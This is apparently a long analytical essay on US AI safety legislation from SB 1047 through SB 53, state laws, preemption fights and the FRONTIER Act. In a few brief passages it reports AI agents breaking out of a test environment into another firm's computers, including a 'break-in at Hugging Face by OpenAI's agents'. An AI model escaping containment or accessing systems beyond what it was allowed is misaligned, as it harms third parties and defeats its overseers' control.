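These groups could support the bill without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Wiener, Olle and Encode Justice's president, Sneha Revanur, told Lovely that they were far more concerned with catastrophes well short of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who do take extinction seriously, also supported the bill. Its threshold of mass casualties or $500 million in damage let both camps campaign for it without agreeing on how much worse the harm could be.

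### Objections to its aims and to its means

Some opponents thought SB 1047 addressed the wrong danger. The Chamber of Progress, a coalition of technology companies, said the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the group urged legislators to concentrate on real criminals and real harms. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, wrote that the bill was heavily skewed towards hypothetical existential risks, according to CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of California's chamber of commerce.

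This resembles the ethics community's argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. But AI Now and DAIR use that argument to ask for more duties, while the Chamber of Progress used it to oppose a duty on the companies it represents. The chamber opposed SB 53 a year later for similar reasons, even though that bill demanded much less. Lofgren also objected to how SB 1047 would work, because companies would have to follow safety guidance that the federal standards agency had not yet written.

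Most of the other opponents said they shared the goal. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), a business coalition said it supported safe AI but called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and asked for a national approach. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a national security matter for the federal government. Microsoft was officially neutral but also preferred a national law. Wiener preferred one too, but did not expect Congress to pass one.

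Open-source advocates objected that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and alter the model, and the developer can't switch off the copies. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warned that the requirement for a "kill switch" would devastate open-source development. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, predicted that start-ups relying on open models would die. Both had interests at stake, since Meta published its models' weights and Li's start-up had money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill.

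Wiener answered the complaint about shutdowns by limiting the duty to models the developer controlled. As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted, he also pointed to a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. The original developer could remain responsible for cheaper modifications, but someone who spent more than that on retraining a model could become its developer under the bill.

These changes addressed only part of the worry. The bill still barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that modified copies would cause mass casualties. A company that kept its weights private could monitor how customers used the model and suspend those who misused it, but a company that published its weights would have had to build safeguards that could withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, or persuade a court that the remaining risk was reasonable. The rule would therefore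 have been harder on open developers, even without a kill switch. Whether that counts against the bill depends on whether publishing such a model's weights is more dangerous than keeping them private.

Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company wanted developers to write their own safety plans, and to share liability for a catastrophe if a plan weaker than best practice had contributed to it. Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's suggestions but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred.

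In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) also accepted the aim, agreeing with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He added that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting.

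Those questions matter a great deal for discrimination, because the same model can hurt people when it ranks job applicants but not when it writes advertisements. They are less useful for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, since the person building it would not register the use as high-risk. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later even though it kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 differed from SB 1047 more in what it required developers to do.

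The Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known organisations in the safety community, blamed lobbying for the veto. Anthony Aguirre (2024), who runs the institute, wrote in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* that the companies fighting the bill believed they should follow their own rules and answer to no one. The ethics community could have made the same complaint about corporate power.

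### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, the computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Li, who had been one of SB 1047's most prominent critics. The group published its final report in June 2025. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which supporters explain how the bill puts the report's recommendations into effect.

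The experts summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They wanted companies to disclose the risks of their models, the steps they took to reduce those risks, and the results of tests before release, including tests by outsiders. They also recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily, much as CSET had proposed. They wanted protection for employees who report dangers that break no existing law, and thresholds that officials could revise as technology changed. They did not endorse any particular bill.

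Wiener's new bill included versions of all of these. It dropped the following parts of SB 1047:

- the duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm
- the ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it
- the ability to shut a model down, which developers needed before they began training
- the annual independent audit
- the annual statement of compliance, signed by a senior executive
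- checks by cloud companies on customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model
- the Board of Frontier Models, a new state body that would have approved changes to the thresholds

SB 53 also protects fewer whistleblowers. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. But it gives covered employees substantial protection. If one shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

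One of the new duties requires large developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, usually every three months. This matters because a developer may use a model for months before the public can. California exempts these summaries from its public records law, so the public cannot see them.

Much like half of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, the final law has developers write their own safety plans and lets the state fine them for violating those plans. It omits the other half, a special rule making developers share liability when an inadequate plan contributes to a catastrophe. Victims must still rely on ordinary liability law, with the difficulties that legal experts described to Eastland.

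The change attracted new partners without winning over the trade associations. Economic Security California Action and Encode sponsored the bill again, and the Secure AI Project, a group that advocates AI safety laws, took the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's place. The legislature's list of supporters included:

- safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative
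- the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California and an ironworkers' council
- child-safety and consumer advocates such as Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute
- privacy and technology-equity groups such as Oakland Privacy and TechEquity Action

The listed opponents were all business groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. No open-source organisation was listed, which makes sense because the bill no longer made developers responsible for what others did with published weights. The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, but this is weak evidence that the changes persuaded senators, since they had passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 to 1.

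AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society were not on the list, which means the ethics community's contribution to SB 53 came mainly from unions and advocacy groups rather than from its best-known research institutes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was also absent. These absences do not imply opposition, because small organisations cannot write to legislators about every bill.

SB 53 gave workers and ethicists a small formal role. It provides for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Three members must represent labour organisations, and three more must come from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The consortium can start work only if legislators fund it. The bill gave nobody a similar role in deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models would have had much more power than the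 consortium, but the bill reserved the board's specialist seats for people from fields such as weapons, cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source software.

### The audit clause in New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators then rewrote it to match most of SB 53.

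New York's bill at first included an audit requirement. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York dropped it during months of negotiations in which industry had a strong influence. The state kept a faster reporting deadline and created an office in its financial regulator to enforce the act. The office can write new rules, including further disclosure requirements, and the companies it oversees must pay for its work. California gave its emergency services office much narrower rule-making powers.

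Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315. In May 2026, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the amendment containing the bill's main definitions, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July. Technology companies lobbied hard against it, but the NYU center notes that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

Under the Senate's text, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. It can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer can forbid it to copy them or take them away. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

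These rules address some of the doubts about auditors' independence, though the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois also requires less disclosure to the state than SB 1047 would have. California's attorney general could have asked for the auditor's full report, whereas the Illinois text lets companies remove trade secrets from the copy they give officials.

The Illinois audit is also narrower than SB 1047's. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its duties to publish a framework and follow it. SB 1047 would also have required the auditor to assess whether the company had taken reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. An Illinois auditor could report no problems at a company that fully followed a weak framework.

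### A first step, or disclosure without safety

Supporters of SB 53 present it as a modest law that legislators can build on. The Secure AI Project argued that its duties were minimal compared with what large developers were already doing voluntarily. But a company that could once drop a voluntary commitment without announcing it must now publish any major change to its framework and explain why. The attorney general can also act if the company makes false statements about its compliance. Within ten months of Newsom signing the law, New York had adopted a shorter reporting deadline and Illinois had adopted an independent audit requirement. Legislators in both states could point to a law that companies were already following.

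Critics reply that a company can comply without making anything safer. In June 2026, more than a hundred organisations wrote to Congress about a federal draft based on the state laws. They praised parts of it, including transparency for the largest developers, but said it "would not require a single company to actually make its product safe." Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists AI Now, Data & Society and several large unions among the signatories. Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 53, also signed.

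The letter was about the federal draft, which would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, and its signatories defended the states' right to pass stronger laws. But their criticism of the draft's duties applies equally to SB 53, which imposes very similar ones. For example, a developer's framework might commit it to withholding any model that could help a novice make a pathogen. If its newest model could do so, SB 53 would let the developer rewrite the framework, release the model, and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release unless the developer's safeguards had reduced the risk to a reasonable level.

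Such a change would be public, and the company could lose customers or prompt legislators to act. That may restrain a company that values its reputation, but the state would still have no power to block a release because of its risks. The Illinois audit will make it harder for a company to break its framework in secret, but the company still decides how much risk the framework allows, so the critics are right on this point even about the strictest of the three enacted laws.

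Disclosure is also less useful to the ethics community because, under all three laws, frameworks need to cover only catastrophic risk, so developers can leave out discrimination and the monitoring of workers. The unions that supported SB 53 therefore helped pass a law that does little about most of the harms their members complain of.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

On 17 May 2024, before Newsom's veto, Colorado passed a law based on how people use AI, the approach he seemed to prefer in his veto message. Alston & Bird (2026) call it the country's first comprehensive state AI law. It covered systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, schooling, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Companies that built or used these systems would have had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination.

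Colorado's law never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* reports that its start date moved from February to 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis called a special session in 2025 partly to revise the law. Attempts to amend its substance failed both then and in that year's regular session, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and civil liberties. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court, and Colorado's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending.

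Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the original, told CBS News (2026) that it had been "pretty aggressive" and he might have been ahead of his time. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

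Legislators removed the duty of care and the requirements for companies to assess their systems' effects, run programmes to manage the risks and report discrimination to the attorney general. Companies must still tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, and people can correct inaccurate personal information. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law has no exemption for small businesses that use these systems, so in that respect it covers more companies.

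California legislators gave up a duty of reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and Colorado legislators gave up a similar duty to prevent discrimination. Both states kept disclosure requirements. Opponents in each state had warned that the stricter version would drive away technology companies. AI safety and AI ethics advocates therefore had a common interest in defending the duty of care, even though they wanted to apply it to different harms.

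It is unclear whether any safety organisation defended the Colorado law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes its replacement as the product of several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more regulation, particularly to protect consumers, and groups worried about the cost to businesses. This description does not show whether safety advocates were among those seeking more regulation. They had less to gain from the law than unions had from SB 53's whistleblower clause, because impact assessments for lending or hiring software would rarely uncover a model that could help make weapons.

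Evidence of reciprocal support is stronger elsewhere. The Future Society and Pour Demain protested when the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice made tests for discrimination optional. The Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group, signed the June 2026 letter warning Congress that the federal draft could eliminate state rules against algorithms that deny loans based on race. But signing a letter takes much less work than sponsoring a bill and lobbying for it, as Economic Security California Action did twice for laws about catastrophic risk.

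## The joint campaign against federal preemption of state AI laws

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states demand more than the federal law does, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Under a federal rule requiring a yearly audit, for example, Illinois could require one every six months only if the rule were a floor. Between May 2025 and June 2026, Republicans made four attempts to limit what states can do about AI, the last one together with a Democrat. AI Now and DAIR joined AI safety groups, unions, child-safety campaigners and some conservatives in opposing preemption.

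### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The moratorium would have barred states, with few exceptions, from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, without adding federal safeguards in their place. Senate supporters used federal broadband money to pressure states.

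The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* collects objections from people with little else in common. Seventeen Republican governors complained that Congress was burying the ban in a budget bill without a public debate. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted states to remain free to curb abuses by large technology companies. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, warned that the wording would block lawsuits by people injured or defrauded by AI systems. Forty state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers also objected.

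The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which represents over 240 organisations, led a letter from civil rights groups. The more than 50 signatories included the NAACP and Color Of Change, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). In *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate*, they asked senators to remove the whole AI moratorium provision because it "cannot be saved through edits." On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from the bill. Senators were probably less opposed to preemption itself than the margin suggests, since Republicans were seeking similar language again within five months.

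### The defence bill and the November 2025 letter

Quinlan (2025) reported the new attempt on 19 November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Supporters hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. That month, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

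About 250 organisations wrote to congressional leaders the same day to oppose the plan. AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society and the Leadership Conference signed the letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), as did Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI from the safety community. Most of the other signatories belonged to neither the safety nor the ethics community, among them teachers' and nurses' unions, parents' groups, Greenpeace USA and the Costume Designers Guild.

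The letter begins with AI in hiring, housing, health care, policing and finance. Most of the harms it documents are ones the ethics community studies, such as chatbots that held sexualised conversations with children, medical software with biased outcomes, and fake sexual images of thousands of women and girls. Large-scale threats appear near the end, in a list of what might follow if Congress removed state safeguards. The list includes rental prices, civil rights violations, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and "the production of biological weapons."

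Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had dismissed the risks in the pause letter as hypothetical, but DAIR could sign the November letter without changing that view. The November letter gives no estimate of how likely a biological attack is, and it does not mention extinction or models escaping human control. The signatories objected that a company could design an algorithm that causes foreseeable harm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public." Gebru had made that complaint about AI companies for years. A safety advocate could make the same complaint about a developer that releases a model it knows to be dangerous.

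The signatories overstated their case somewhat, because a ban on state AI laws would have left federal law in force, and a company might still have had to answer to a federal agency or court. They also argued that people adopt a new technology, such as the car, more readily when the law protects them from its dangers, in a passage taken almost word for word from a statement by 140 organisations against the moratorium.

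When Congress released the text of the defence bill on 7 December, the preemption language was not in it.

### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme.

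The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. His lawyers have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with an existing federal law. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, made this point within days of Trump signing the order. A group of civil rights organisations also objected that Trump was trying to expand presidential power, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*.

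In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that, despite the order, states were regulating AI more and more six months later.

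### What the Great American AI Act offered

Only Congress could settle the question of preemption. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They argued that a law on such a transformative technology would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, the draft would create federal duties in exchange for taking power from the states.

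The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* places most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, as California already requires. But several other duties are stricter than the states'. A developer would have to report a loss of control over a model, or a failure of its safeguards, within 15 days even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

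Twice a year, a federally licensed auditor would check whether each large developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Illinois auditors will check only compliance. Fines could reach $1 million a day for a continuing violation. All employees and contractors could report violations of federal AI law without losing their jobs, and anyone whose employer retaliated could claim double back pay.

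The auditor would judge a framework by whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage:

expected damage = 0.10 × $100 billion = $10 billion

Read literally, the draft would let the developer release this model if its expected benefits came to $11 billion. Federal officials could set stricter requirements for audits, but the comparison does not account for who receives the benefits and who suffers the damage. The draft would also exempt audit reports from public records requests and make auditors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe they failed to prevent, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

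In exchange, states could not adopt or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." This ban covers much more than the federal duties do.

| | Main federal duties | Ban on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Any AI model |
| Companies | Mostly those with more than $500 million in revenue | Any developer, including one that fine-tunes someone else's model |
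| Harms | Catastrophic risk | Any harm |
| Start | Frameworks and first audits due within a year | Immediately |
| End | Three years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

For instance, a state could not make a small company test its hiring model for bias before selling it, even though the federal duties would cover neither that company nor that harm. Because the ban would start before the federal duties, the largest developers could go up to a year without any enforceable duty to publish a framework.

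### Rules on behaviour and rules on development

The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before releasing it, including choosing training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe to release. States would keep their power over the sale and use of AI products. The groups that signed the June 2026 letter argued that this distinction would not work in practice, because developers largely set a model's behaviour in training.

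Suppose a state prohibits companies from offering a chatbot that tells users how to build a biological weapon. Although the law mentions only the finished product, a company could argue that it can obey only by training the model to refuse and testing the result, so the state is regulating development. It would then ask a court to strike the law down. The maker of lending software could say the same about a ban on algorithms that deny loans because of race. The signatories pointed to AB 1064, a California bill to keep certain risky chatbots away from children. It covered only the deployment and operation of chatbots, but critics complained that companies would have to change how they trained and evaluated their models.

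The company would not have an easy case, because the draft expressly protects state laws on the offering and use of AI products. A company can also comply without changing how it trains a model, by putting a filter between the model and its users, as Anthropic does to catch requests about weapons. Demand Progress and the other signatories answer that developers treat such filters as a thin last line of defence in their own safety frameworks. Their argument is strongest for laws that require tests before release, because the draft's definition of development explicitly includes such tests. Both communities have asked for these tests since 2023.

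The signatories worried more about the threat of a lawsuit than about any ruling. A state attorney general with a limited budget might not enforce a law if doing so meant years of litigation against some of the world's richest companies. Colorado's experience gives this some support. Its legislators replaced their AI law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, although they already wanted to revise it.

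### The case for one national rule

The sponsors replied that the ban was narrow. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), states would keep their general laws on civil rights, labour, copyright, consumer privacy and child sexual abuse material, and victims could still bring product liability claims. The main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws would become federal law, and state attorneys general could help enforce them. The three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject.

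Trahan's office also named two California laws that the draft would override. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which the sponsors considered too much to ask of start-ups and open-source developers. The other, which the draft would partly replace with voluntary standards, requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. Gebru and her co-authors had asked for both measures in 2023, and the pause letter's signatories had also wanted watermarking.

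Industry argues for a single rule mainly on cost, since a company that sells the same model in every state may have to follow many different laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. The association estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

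The argument from expertise is more persuasive. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which currently receives $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal government pay scale. Few states could match that. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) added that federal legislation was urgent because officials had recently improvised their response to a frontier AI company, using legal powers that "were not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind."

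The June signatories answered that there was no patchwork to fix, because states had deliberately harmonised the few regulatory laws they had passed. This is largely true of the laws on frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, which includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The signatories' claim is less true of other AI laws, such as the broad law Connecticut passed in 2026 over the industry's objections. But the draft would have left states free to regulate how companies use AI, so much of the variation among these other laws would have remained.

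### The refusal to trade

Demand Progress's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) dates the letter to 18 June. The signatories called several provisions worthwhile, including workforce training, federal standards and transparency for the largest developers. They also thought the audit rules and the role for state attorneys general deserved consideration, but wanted Congress to pass these measures separately. They said they did not oppose a national approach and would welcome a strong federal floor.

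The refusal was risky because Congress might never pass the audits without preemption. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and many Republicans presumably wanted preemption from the deal. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, though groups representing industry, labour and civil society all opposed it.

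AI safety groups had the most to lose by opposing the draft, since the duties it would impose addressed their main concern. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the ban on state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the AI safety campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

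ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. MacKenzie reports in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* that it also collected thousands of petitions from voters there, together with Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others. In June ARI released a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers in 42 states, led by Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. State lawmakers had their own interest in opposing the ban, because it would have taken away some of their power to legislate.

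They also argued on democratic grounds that Congress had let technology companies write their own rules for social media and should not repeat the mistake. According to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, the law professor Zephyr Teachout called the bill illegitimate "as a democratic matter" at an ARI press conference because people must be able to respond to a new technology as it develops. Voters elect Congress too, but those who want stricter rules can often influence a state legislature sooner, and a federal ceiling would prevent that legislature from acting.

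In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### Civil rights in the federal draft

The Leadership Conference also objected to what the draft left out. The draft's audits would cover only catastrophic risk, so software would not fail an audit for wrongly rejecting a million job applicants. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, a vice president at the coalition's technology centre, told the ARI press conference that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable."

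The sponsors had promised to preserve state civil rights laws. However, a general ban on discrimination does not require developers to test their models before release, and the draft would have stopped states from adding that requirement.

In July, the coalition set out what it wanted instead in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026). It asked for mandatory bias tests, independent audits of AI used in areas such as housing, jobs and credit, and a right for individuals to sue. It also wanted Congress to write into law disparate impact liability, which lets someone win a discrimination case without proving that the discrimination was intentional. For example, if a tenant-screening program recommends that landlords exclude qualified Black renters, the renters may be able to show the pattern in its recommendations but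 would struggle to prove that the developer intended it. The Trump administration was trying to eliminate this kind of liability.

Data & Society and ARI both signed the letter. So at least one group that campaigns on AI safety endorsed detailed demands on discrimination, as well as the shared demand that Congress leave state laws alone.

### Why blocking a bill is easier than writing one

Groups can work together to block a bill as long as they agree that it is worse than what they already have, even if they disagree about what Congress should pass instead. Suppose a safety group most wants a federal law on dangerous models, while a civil rights group most wants one on biased hiring software. If a bill bans state laws and offers neither group enough in return, both will oppose it. If states keep their power to regulate AI, the safety group can also ask one state for audits while the civil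 rights group asks another for bias tests.

Writing a bill would force the campaign's members to choose which risks to address. In its *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”*, the Consumer Federation of America refused to support or amend the draft. It asked Congress for laws on privacy, scams, dangerous chatbots, surveillance pricing and data centres. None of these directly addresses loss of control or AI-assisted weapons, which Steinhauser had praised the draft for covering.

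A coalition built on opposition can also split if legislators offer some members a better deal. Steinhauser said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," which leaves room to negotiate. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed combining "one federal rulebook" with a duty of care for AI developers and safeguards for children, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

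In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would again override state AI laws. Such a law could give a safety group that had campaigned for SB 1047 much of what it had wanted, while a civil rights group might lose state rules on biased software and get little in return.

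## The FRONTIER Act and the call for binding federal standards

The FRONTIER Act is a bill that would place federal duties on companies that train the most capable AI models and override some state laws on the same subject. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, after seven weeks of revising their June draft. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats co-sponsored it. Several consumer and AI safety groups thought it much better than the draft. But in September, twenty organisations asked the Senate to let the government set the safety standards and to leave states free to go further.

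### Who the bill would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bases duties on the size of both the model and the company. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. If a company used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve the model's reasoning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would cross the threshold.

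Companies in a higher tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; report risks from internal use |
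| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

A company has to meet both financial tests to enter a tier. A company that had spent $20 billion on a model but had nothing to sell would stay in the lowest tier and not need a safety framework. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model that falls below the EU's threshold.

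### From training to release

Suppose all the bill's duties are in force and a very large developer is about to train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb, training will take 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so this will be a frontier model.

Before training starts, the company would have to register with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, and publish a safety framework. The framework would have to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how the company will decide whether to release a model or use it internally. California's law lets companies decide how strict their frameworks are, but under the FRONTIER Act the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements and review them every year. A company that broke its own framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

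The company must also have hired an "independent verification organization" that the Under Secretary has licensed. The verifier can see unredacted records and question staff, and it reports to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. It judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, the same test as in the June draft. A second outside firm checks once a year whether the company has followed its framework.

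Suppose the verifier finds that skilled users can get past the model's safeguards and obtain help making a pathogen, and it recommends better filters. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has 7 days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

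The company could release the model even if the verifier called its plan inadequate. The Under Secretary would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill does not penalize a developer that ignores a recommendation. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix such gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent."

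A court could stop the release if releasing the model would violate the company's own framework. The company might then rewrite the framework and publish a justification within 30 days, as it can in California, but the new version would have to meet the federal minimum. The protection therefore depends largely on how strict the Under Secretary makes that minimum.

When the company releases the model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, the risk assessments and their results, and how far outsiders took part in the assessments. The company can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and sends the Under Secretary the full text.

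A month later, the model breaks out of a test environment and into another firm's computers, much as OpenAI's agents did in July. The company must report the incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it lost control of the model, even if nobody was hurt. The June draft allowed 15 days. If someone's life is in immediate danger, the company must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, said that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors" in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the public would learn little about individual cases, because the reports would be confidential and Congress would receive only anonymised totals each year.

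### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must come from a single incident and exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It must also result from the model helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

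The first order is provisional and lasts at most 45 days. Normally the company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide the case. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on current facts.

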